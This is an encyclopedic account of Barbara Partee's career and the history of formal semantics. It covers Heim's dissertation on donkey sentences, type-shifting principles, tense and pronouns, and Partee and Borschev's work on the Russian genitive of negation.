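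Heim's dissertation, which Partee considers a good candidate for the best ever written in semantics, began with a workshop. In 1978–79 Partee brought together linguists, a psychologist, philosophers and a researcher in artificial intelligence to discuss indefinites, phrases like "a donkey". These seemed neither to refer to something, as names do, nor to behave like ordinary quantifiers. Heim realised that nobody there had a solution. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Peter Geach:

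- Every man who owns a donkey beats it.

Logicians normally treat "a donkey" as "there is a donkey such that ...". But if that quantifier stays inside the clause "who owns a donkey", it cannot reach "it", which is then left without an interpretation. If it covers the whole sentence, the sentence is about one particular donkey. What the sentence actually seems to mean is:

∀x∀y[(x is a man and y is a donkey and x owns y) → x beats y]

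Here "a donkey" seems to mean "every donkey". Heim proposed that "a donkey" contributes a variable, y, and the condition that y is a donkey, rather than acting as a quantifier. In Geach's sentence, "every" binds both variables, which gives the formula above. In "A man owns a donkey", no quantifier binds them, and the sentence is true if the variables can be matched to a man and a donkey he owns. The "there is" therefore comes from the definition of truth, and "a" doesn't need two meanings.

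Heim compared a conversation to a file. An indefinite opens a new card, and a pronoun or a definite phrase like "the donkey" goes back to an old one. The meaning of a sentence is then the change it makes to the file, and its truth conditions follow from that. An example of Partee's, which Heim used in the dissertation, shows why truth conditions alone are not enough:

- One of the ten marbles is not in the bag.
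- Nine of the ten marbles are in the bag.

The two sentences are true in the same circumstances, but a speaker can naturally continue with "It is probably under the sofa" only after the first, because it adds a card for the missing marble.

Partee chaired Heim's committee, and Heim received the degree in 1982. Kamp had independently developed a very similar theory, which he published in 1981. Heim and Kamp shared the 2024 Rolf Schock Prize in Logic and Philosophy for their "(mutually independent) conception and early development of dynamic semantics for natural language", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Irene Heim*. Kratzer (2021), in *David Lewis and his place in the history of formal semantics*, traces one part of the theory, the treatment of indefinites as variables, to Lewis's 1975 paper on adverbs like "always" and "usually".

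Chierchia, whose committee Partee also chaired, took up Carlson's work on kinds and looked at other cases where a property becomes a subject, as in "Honesty is a virtue" or "Blue is a nice colour". Montague's system of types keeps properties and individuals strictly apart, which makes such sentences awkward to analyse. In his 1984 dissertation, Chierchia proposed that every property also has a counterpart among the individuals. "Runs" denotes the property and "to run" its counterpart. "Tries" must apply to an individual, so "John tries to run" is good and "John tries runs" is not. This also revised Partee's own 1971 analysis, in which "to win" denoted a property. She is fairly sure that Chierchia was the first linguist to challenge Montague's types. When philosophers had asked her why she used a logic with types, she could only say that Montague had provided it.

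Craige Roberts (1987) started from a problem with Heim and Kamp's theories. The theories correctly predict that a speaker who says "John wants to catch a fish and eat it" cannot continue with "It's probably under the boat now", because the fish exists only in John's wishes. But the speaker can continue with "Maybe he would share it with me", even though that sentence is also outside the description of the wish. Roberts argued that "would" continues the supposition, so a listener understands "if he caught one, maybe he would share it". She called this modal subordination. Academic Tree's *Barbara H. Partee, Ph.D*, a user-compiled list, includes Roberts among about twenty of Partee's doctoral students at Amherst.

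### Quantifiers in other languages

Nearly all this work was about English and its relatives. In 1981 Cooper and the logician Jon Barwise proposed that every language has noun phrases that work like Montague's quantifiers. Partee, Bach and Kratzer obtained NSF funding to test this, and worked with Eloise Jelinek, a specialist in the indigenous languages of North America, and other colleagues and students. Partee, Bach, Kratzer and Jelinek edited the resulting book, *Quantification in Natural Languages*, published in 1995.

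They distinguished two ways of expressing quantity. English can express it in the noun phrase, as in "Most quadratic equations have two solutions", or with an adverb, as in "A quadratic equation usually has two solutions". They called the first D-quantification, after "determiner", and the second A-quantification, where the A covers adverbs, auxiliaries and affixes on the verb. Jelinek argued in the volume that Straits Salish, spoken on the Pacific coast around the border between the United States and Canada, has only A-quantification. If she is right, the universal is false, and quantification in the noun phrase, which Montague had treated as the basic case, is optional for languages.

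The semanticist Seth Cable called the volume a landmark in the study of how meaning varies between languages, in the programme for *The Past, Present and Future of Formal Semantics*, the University of Pennsylvania's 2021 symposium in Partee's honour. Cable teaches at Amherst, so he was partly praising his own department's work. But the project did test a proposed universal on languages whose grammars could have disproved it, which the study of English could not do.

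### How far she founded the field

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Barbara Hall Partee* says she "helped to found" formal semantics by integrating Montague's work into Chomskyan linguistics. Partee herself thinks Montague, Lewis and Max Cresswell probably had the biggest early impact.

In Germany, Arnim von Stechow and the mathematician Klaus Brockhaus gave a paper called "Formale Semantik" in 1970 without having heard of Montague. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had tried to bring linguists and logicians together in the 1950s, read their work at Konstanz in 1971. He told von Stechow that it had gone almost as far as Montague's and that he should read Montague. Europeans wrote eighteen of the twenty-five papers in the published volume from Keenan's 1973 conference in Cambridge. The Amsterdam Colloquia, still a major forum for the subject, began in the mid-1970s. German publishers brought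 out four textbooks on Montague grammar in the 1970s, before a full one appeared in English.

Formal semantics would therefore have existed without Amherst. Some of the work was also better elsewhere. At a conference in Konstanz in 1978, Partee saw that von Stechow and Kratzer were far ahead of the Americans on how meaning depends on context. Amherst's advantage was its size. Heim, who knew both places, thought the work at Konstanz was excellent, but found many more advanced students and faculty working on semantics at Amherst. They also worked in the same department as syntacticians and phonologists.

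Pauline Jacobson, a semanticist at Brown who did not study under Partee, wrote in her abstract for the 2021 symposium that the development of classical Montague grammar and its applications to linguistics "come directly from Barbara Partee". This is too generous about the development, given what Thomason, Bach, Parsons and David Dowty contributed, but nearer the truth about the applications. Jacobson also mentioned the "Partee sentences" that all semanticists know, whose point is often clear from the example itself, as with the one about the marbles.

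The claim that Partee united Montague's semantics with Chomsky's syntax is harder to defend. She writes in MIT Linguistics' *Heim Tributes* that she began trying in 1972 and gave up after a few years, because Chomsky resisted the effort and new theories of syntax without transformations looked promising. She credits Heim and Kratzer with bringing the two together. *Going Heim*, UConn's 2015 announcement of a workshop on Heim's work, likewise credits Heim's dissertation with showing that they could be unified.

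Heim arrived at Amherst with a low opinion of MIT syntax but revised it in Williams's course. Partee had assumed that a serious semantics made transformations less necessary. Heim thought a serious semantics "makes the game harder," because linguists who can explain something in either the syntax or the semantics still have to find out which explanation is right. Heim's dissertation was the first in formal semantics to use a Chomskyan syntax.

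Heim applied for a job at MIT in 1982, but the department hired the philosopher James Higginbotham and gave her a postdoctoral position. It hired her in 1989, by Partee's dating. Partee later asked Chomsky whether his attitude to formal semantics had changed by then. "No", he replied. "Formal semantics had changed." She takes this as an allusion to Heim's dissertation, though her reading is a guess about a brief remark. Ordinary Working Grammarian's blog post *The History of Semantics at MIT* (2020) points out that nobody had yet written that history. It lists Higginbotham's influence and the influence of MIT syntacticians on Heim among the topics such a history would have to cover.

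By then formal semantics was a normal part of linguistics. Altshuler (2022), in *Introduction*, calls it the most recent of the current subfields to flourish and dates its development to the mid-1980s. Partee points to the same years, when textbooks appeared and departments began to employ more than one semanticist. Her students took some of those jobs. Chierchia went to Brown, Roberts to Ohio State, and Heim to Texas and then MIT, where she trained many semanticists.

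### Honours and a history

The American Academy elected Partee in 1984, and she was president of the LSA in 1986. The National Academy of Sciences elected her in 1989, in its section for psychological and cognitive sciences. In 1992 she and Kamp won the Max Planck research prize, which paid for joint work on context-dependence. Her National Academy profile calls it a Humboldt Prize, probably because the Max Planck Society and the Humboldt Foundation awarded it together. The LSA gave her its Victoria A. Fromkin award for lifetime service in 2016. The British Academy, of which she is a fellow, gave her its Neil and Saras Smith Medal for Linguistics in 2018.

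Sources date her Benjamin Franklin Medal to either 2020 or 2021. The Franklin Institute lists it under 2021, and the medal symposium took place in April of that year. The 2020 date may come from the Institute's profile of her, which was written in March 2020.

Partee retired in 2004, although UMass Amherst's *Graduate Faculty* (2016) lists 2003 beside her emerita title. She and the linguist Mark Liberman were the founding editors of the *Annual Review of Linguistics*, which published its first volume in 2015.

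Her main project since about 2011 has been a book on the history of formal semantics. She has searched Montague's papers at UCLA and interviewed von Stechow, Heim and others, partly to avoid relying only on her own memory. In November 2015 she joined Cresswell, Kamp, Thomason and Montague's biographer Ivano Caponigro at a workshop in Michigan on the origins of the field. Partee (2015), in *Barbara at U Michigan*, describes the questions that she, Thomason and Caponigro circulated beforehand, many of them about who had influenced whom. She has published parts of this history in articles and in the opening chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Formal Semantics*. The American Academy still lists the book as her current project.

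## Her research on tense, noun phrases and Russian

In her 1973 paper "Some Structural Analogies between Tenses and Pronouns in English", Partee argued against the way logicians treated the past tense. The paper includes "I didn't turn off the stove", one of the "Partee sentences" that semanticists know.

### Tense

The logicians' past tense was a quantifier over times. LibreTexts' *Tense relates Topic Time to the Time of Utterance* gives the rule, where t is a time and TU is the time of speaking:

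past(p) is true at TU if and only if ∃t[t < TU ∧ p is true at t]

"It rained" is true, in other words, if there is a time before now at which it rains. Now suppose that a woman driving away from home with her husband says "I didn't turn off the stove". Her sentence has both a past tense and a negation, and the rule allows two ways of combining them:

- ∃t[t < TU ∧ ¬(I turn off the stove at t)]
- ¬∃t[t < TU ∧ I turn off the stove at t]

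The upper formula requires only a past time at which she was not turning off the stove. Any moment of last night's sleep qualifies, so the formula is true even if the stove is off. The lower one requires that she has never turned it off, so it is false if she did so last Tuesday. She means that she didn't turn it off during a particular stretch of time, the few minutes before they left.

Pronouns work in much the same way. A man who says "She left me" may not have mentioned any woman before, but he expects his listener to know which one he means. Both tenses and pronouns can depend on something mentioned earlier. In "Ann gave a party on Friday and Bea got drunk", Bea got drunk at the party, just as "she" in a second sentence could refer to Ann. A quantifier can also control either one. In "Whenever Ann phoned, Bea was asleep", the time of Bea's sleep varies with the phone calls, as "her"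 varies with the students in "Every student raised her hand".

Partee's stove example does not quite prove that tenses refer to times. People who say "Everyone is here" don't mean everyone in the world, and a listener could limit a quantifier over times in the same way, so that "I didn't turn off the stove" means "at no time in those few minutes did I turn off the stove". *Some structural disanalogies between pronouns and tenses* re-examines Partee's parallels, and two more that Kratzer added in 1998, to see which require a common analysis. Most current theories give pronouns and tenses quite different structures, but any theory of tense now has to account for how the context supplies the time.

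### Noun phrases with more than one type

Montague had given every noun phrase the same semantic type, a set of properties. Older accounts distinguished three uses, which Winter (2022), in *On Partee’s “Noun Phrase Interpretation and Type-Shifting Principles”*, illustrates with a trumpeter. In "Look at the trumpeter over there!" the noun phrase picks out an individual. In "Mary is a trumpeter" it describes Mary, and in "Every trumpeter likes Schoenberg" it is a quantifier. In her 1987 paper, Partee kept Montague's type but brought back the other two:

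- e: an individual
- ⟨e,t⟩: a property, which returns true or false for each individual
- ⟨⟨e,t⟩,t⟩: a set of properties

Montague could already deal with "Mary is a trumpeter", because in his analysis the verb "be" turns the set of properties denoted by "a trumpeter" into a property. Partee pointed out that "a trumpeter" is also understood as a property in "Berg considers Mary a trumpeter", which has no "be". She also used the sentence "John is competent in semantics and an authority on unicorns". The word "and" normally joins expressions of the same type, and "competent in semantics" does not denote a set of properties, so "an authority on unicorns" should not denote one here either.

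Partee drew another argument from pronouns. "Berg came in. He looked tired" is fine, but "Every composer came in. He looked tired" is not. Following Kamp and Heim, she supposed that a later "he" needs a noun phrase that stands for an individual, as "Berg" can and "every composer" usually can't. This difference disappears if both phrases have only Montague's type. She still needed that type for phrases like "King John and every peasant", where the name must have the same type as the quantifier.

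Her solution was type-shifting, in which a noun phrase starts with one type and moves to another when its context requires it. In the following table, P and Q are properties and N is a set of properties.

| Operation | From | To | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | individual | set of properties | LIFT(x) = λP[P(x)] |
| LOWER | set of properties | individual | LOWER(LIFT(x)) = x, otherwise undefined |
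| IDENT | individual | property | IDENT(x) = λy[y = x] |
| IOTA | property | individual | the one individual with P, undefined unless there is exactly one |
| A | property | set of properties | A(P) = λQ[∃x(P(x) ∧ Q(x))] |
| THE | property | set of properties | THE(P) = λQ[∃x(∀y(P(y) ↔ y = x) ∧ Q(x))] |
| BE | set of properties | property | BE(N) = λy[N(λz[z = y])] |

Montague treated the operation BE as the meaning of the verb "be", but Partee separated it from the verb. In her account, "be" and "consider" only require a property, and BE derives one from the meaning of a noun phrase.

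To see how it works, take a model with three individuals: Fido and Rex, who are dogs, and Tom, who is a cat. Each property corresponds to the set of individuals that have it. "A dog" then denotes all the sets with at least one dog in them:

{Fido}, {Rex}, {Fido, Rex}, {Fido, Tom}, {Rex, Tom}, {Fido, Rex, Tom}

Only {Tom} and the empty set are missing. "A dog barked" is true if the set of those who barked is on the list. For "Fido is a dog", BE picks out the sets with a single member, {Fido} and {Rex}, and puts their members together. The result is {Fido, Rex}, the set of dogs. Fido belongs to it, so the sentence is true, and "Tom is a dog" is false. The calculation in symbols is:

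BE(A(dog)) = λy[∃x(dog(x) ∧ x = y)] = λy[dog(y)]

The last step holds because some dog is identical to y only if y is a dog.

Applying LIFT and then BE gives the same result as applying IDENT. LIFT turns Fido into the set of all his properties, and the only one-member set among these is {Fido}, so BE gives {Fido}, which IDENT produces directly from Fido. Partee claimed that BE was the only operation that makes these two routes agree and respects "and", "or" and "not". Shimada (2017), in *BE Is Not the Unique Homomorphism That Makes the Partee Triangle Commute*, showed that this is true only if the operation must also respect infinitely long combinations. The correction makes no difference in a model with finitely many individuals, like the one with the dogs.

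Partee cared about such mathematical properties because she thought they explained why some operations need no words. Polish has no articles, so "Anna je jabłko" can mean that Anna is eating an apple or the apple, but not that she is eating every apple. On Partee's account, "jabłko" denotes a property, and A, THE or IOTA can apply to it without being expressed by a word. These operations are natural enough for any language to use this way, but an operation meaning "every" is not.

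This is also where later researchers have disagreed with her most. According to Winter, those who work on languages like Polish and Russian generally agree that the silent operations need strong restrictions, and some would drop a few of them altogether. In English too, if Fido were the only dog, BE would make "Fido is every dog" true, but nobody would say it. Partee's explanation was that people have a better way to say the same thing, "Fido is the only dog". Winter's counterexample is the premiere of Beethoven's Fourth Piano Concerto. If Beethoven was the only pianist there, one can say that every pianist at the premiere was among the performers, but not that the soloist was every pianist at the premiere. If the only problem were that a simpler sentence was available, both should sound equally odd.

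The operations also wrongly allow some sentences with names. IDENT gives "Sue" the property of being Sue, yet "I considered Mary Sue" is bad, while "I considered Mary the champion" is fine. Semanticists have nevertheless kept the idea that one noun phrase can have several types, and have used it to analyse bare plurals, numerals and many kinds of predicate.

Partee soon saw a use for it in comparing languages. In *Domains of Quantification and Semantic Typology* (1990), she discusses Helen de Hoop's proposal that in several languages a noun phrase can be a quantifier only if it has nominative or accusative case, while a noun phrase in the partitive case can only be a predicate or a predicate modifier. Partee later pursued a similar connection between case and type in Russian.

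### Mathematics or psychology?

Partee appealed to mathematics to explain which meanings human languages leave unspoken, though the boundary between mathematics and psychology in semantics had worried her for some time. She published a paper called "Semantics: Mathematics or Psychology?" in 1979. The dispute is older than formal semantics. In her 2020 lecture, Partee quotes John Stuart Mill, who considered logic a branch of psychology, and contrasts him with Frege, whose main complaint was that this view confuses being true with being taken to be true. Linguists revived the issue when they borrowed the logicians' tools, since they wanted to describe what speakers know.

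The two views conflict over a problem about belief, which Postal thought refuted the theory. The theory implies that anyone who believes one mathematical truth believes them all. Montague, following Rudolf Carnap, treated the meaning of a sentence as a function that gives its truth value in every possible world, and all theorems have the same function. By compositionality, replacing part of a sentence with something that has the same meaning cannot change the meaning of the whole, so one theorem can replace another after "Ann believes that". The same argument applies to any two logically equivalent sentences, however hard it is to see that they are equivalent.

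The truth of a sentence about Ann's beliefs depends on Ann's mind, and she has not worked out everything that follows from what she believes. Giving all theorems the same meaning is therefore a problem for such sentences, though a mathematician might not mind it. So it is hard to keep psychology out of semantics, even for someone interested only in truth conditions. One possible repair is to include a sentence's structure in its meaning, since different theorems have different parts. But then "Ann sings and Bea dances" would differ in meaning from "Bea dances and Ann sings", and probably no one could believe one without the other.

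Partee replied to Postal that no rival theory does better. This is a sensible reason to keep using the theory, but it doesn't solve the problem.

### Prague and Moscow

In Prague, Partee worked with Eva Hajičová and Petr Sgall on how quantifiers are affected by a sentence's topic (roughly, what it is about) and focus (roughly, what is new). "Ann usually drinks *coffee* in the morning" is about what she drinks in the morning, while "Ann usually drinks coffee in the *morning*" is about when she drinks it. The three published a book on the subject in 1998.

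Her main collaborator in Moscow was Vladimir Borschev of VINITI, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Moscow semanticists such as Jurij Apresjan and Elena Paducheva had a strong tradition of studying word meaning. They broke a verb's meaning into simpler components and described in detail how it changed from one construction to another. Formal semanticists had exact rules for combining meanings but often analyzed a word like "dog" no further than dog(x). Partee and Borschev wanted to combine the two approaches, and an NSF grant for the "Integration of Lexical and Compositional Semantics" supported them from 1999 to 2003. A second grant, for 2004 to 2007, was for work on the genitive of negation. Paducheva, the syntactician Yakov Testelets and Igor Yanovich also worked with them on Russian negation.

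Partee taught at the Russian State University for the Humanities (RGGU) in 2000, 2001 and 2003, and lectured at Moscow State University in 2005. Her handout for the Moscow State course, *Lecture 3. Noun Phrases and Generalized Quantifiers* (Partee 2005), includes a problem that she and her students had worked on together. English speakers say "There are three cats" but not "There is every cat". Barwise and Cooper had explained this by showing that the second sentence would be true in the same circumstances as "Every cat is a cat", which is uninformative. Partee wanted a Russian sentence that would distinguish words like "three" from words like "every" just as clearly.

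The tests she tried in 2000 did not work well. In 2001 the class settled on the sentence "U nego est' ... sestra", "He has ... sister", with the noun in whatever form the missing word required. Numbers and the words for "several" and "many" can fill the gap, but the words for "all" and "these" cannot. The noun matters because a person can easily have any number of sisters, including none. By Partee's count, finding this test took her three years and four classes of students.

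### The genitive of negation

Russian marks the role of a noun by its case. The subject is normally in the nominative, and a past-tense verb agrees with it. Under negation, however, some subjects can appear in the genitive, and the verb is then neuter singular whatever the noun:

- Otvet ne prišel. (answer-NOMINATIVE not came-MASCULINE) "The answer has not arrived."
- Otveta ne prišlo. (answer-GENITIVE not came-NEUTER) "No answer came."

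A speaker who uses the nominative assumes that there is an answer, which may be delayed in the post. With the genitive, there need not be an answer. Apresjan discussed a similar pair of sentences about frost. "Moroz ne čuvstvovalsja", with the nominative, means that nobody felt the frost, perhaps because everyone had dressed warmly. "Moroza ne čuvstvovalos'", with the genitive, means that there was no frost.

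Partee and Borschev started from a 1980 book by the American linguist Leonard Babby. Babby divided sentences into a theme, what the speaker is talking about, and a rheme, what the speaker asserts about it. He held that negation applies only to the rheme. In "Otvet ne prišel" the answer is the theme, so the speaker denies only that it came. "Otveta ne prišlo" is all rheme, so the negation covers the answer as well. Babby also required the genitive noun phrase to be indefinite and the verb to contribute almost no meaning of its own.

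Partee and Borschev at first agreed about theme and rheme, but Borschev and Partee (2002), in *The Russian Genitive of Negation*, changed their minds because of examples like this:

- Ja iskal kefir. Kefira v magazine ne bylo. "I was looking for kefir. There wasn't any kefir in the store."

The speaker has just mentioned kefir, and puts it at the start of the next sentence with the intonation Russians use for a theme. By Babby's rule the noun should be nominative, but it is genitive. The word for "answer" behaves the same way after "I wrote to him and waited for an answer". Babby could reply that the kefir is old information but still part of the rheme, so this argument depends on how one defines a theme.

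A stronger argument comes from the Russian word for "no one", which always falls under the negation of its sentence. Partee and Borschev (2002), in *Genitive of Negation and Scope of Negation in Russian Existential Sentences*, credit the students in her spring 2000 seminar at RGGU with help on this pair:

- Nikto tam ne byl. (nominative)
- Nikogo tam ne bylo. (genitive)

Both mean "No one was there". The nominative version is rarer but does occur, which it should not if falling under negation were what produced the genitive. A Google search of Russian in Latin letters in July 2000 found 63 genitives and 2 nominatives, and one in Cyrillic the following April found hundreds of genitives and 33 nominatives. The writers who used the nominative had a known group in mind and meant that no one in it was there, or had ever been there. The linguist Aleksandr Peškovskij had noticed a similar contrast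 decades earlier with the grosh, a small coin. "Not one grosh" in the genitive means that the speaker has no money, while in the nominative it means that none of the coins under discussion are in the speaker's pocket, though other money may be.

Partee and Borschev proposed that the choice of case depends on the speaker's perspective on the situation. Sentences of this kind involve a thing and a location, and a speaker can start from either one. The starting point must normally exist. In "Otvet ne prišel" the starting point is the answer, and the speaker denies that it has reached its destination. In "Otveta ne prišlo" the starting point is the place where the speaker is waiting, and the speaker denies that any answer has turned up there. Their account also covers the frost example because a location can be someone's field of perception, an idea they took from Paducheva's work on verbs like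 "be felt" and "be observed".

If this is right, the genitive should presuppose the location. They tested this with a place that might not exist:

- Petja na koncerte ne byl. (nominative)
- Peti na koncerte ne bylo. (genitive)

Both sentences mean "Petja was not at the concert". A speaker can naturally add "There was no concert" after the nominative sentence but not after the genitive one. Babby had excluded sentences like the genitive one from his existential class, because a name isn't indefinite and Petja exists. For Partee and Borschev, existence is always relative to a location, so the genitive sentence can deny that Petja was among the people at the concert without denying that he exists.

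Other linguists looked for the explanation in syntax. David Pesetsky argued in 1982 that genitive subjects are underlying objects. The subject of "arrive" may be an underlying object but the subject of "sing" is not, which would explain why "Lena didn't sing" allows only the nominative. His analysis would also explain why ordinary direct objects can take the genitive under negation. It does not by itself explain the difference in meaning when both cases are possible. Partee and Borschev took no position on the syntax. They called their account a friendly amendment to Babby's and said the status of perspective needed more work.

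By 2007 they thought that a change of perspective was probably the meaning side of a change in how a verb's participants line up with grammatical roles. "John loaded hay onto the wagon" and "John loaded the wagon with hay", one of the pairs from Partee's dissertation, differ in the same general way. They were also considering an idea that Olga Kagan had developed at about the same time: the genitive might shift a noun phrase from an individual to a property. "Otveta" would then denote the property of being an answer, and the sentence would mean that nothing at the location has it:

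¬∃x[answer(x) ∧ x is at the location]

This formula doesn't refer to a particular answer, so no answer has to exist. Petja is a harder case, because "Peti" still seems to refer to him. IDENT could turn him into the property of being Petja, but the speaker still takes his existence for granted. In *Pros and Cons of a Type-Shifting Approach to Russian Genitive of Negation* (2007), Borschev and Partee gave arguments on both sides and left the matter unresolved.

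Others have since been more confident. The survey *The Genitive of Negation in Russian* (2013) reports that recent analyses treat genitive noun phrases as properties. Kagan (2024) notes that linguists have now proposed this for every type of genitive object in Russian, including the partitive ("some water") and the objects of verbs like "wait for", where the thing awaited may not exist. It is less clear how the meaning comes about. In *Verbal semantic shifts under negation, intensionality, and imperfectivity* (2009), Partee and Borschev saw a problem for compositionality because the same choice of case does not seem to mean the same thing across these constructions.

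The genitive case itself also cannot be responsible for the property meaning in every language. Arkadiev's *Object Genitive/Partitive of Negation* gives the Polish sentence "Nie lubię Marii" ("I don't like Mary"), where the genitive is obligatory even though Mary is a particular person whom the speaker knows. The property analysis is therefore an account of how Russian speakers choose a case where Polish speakers have no choice.
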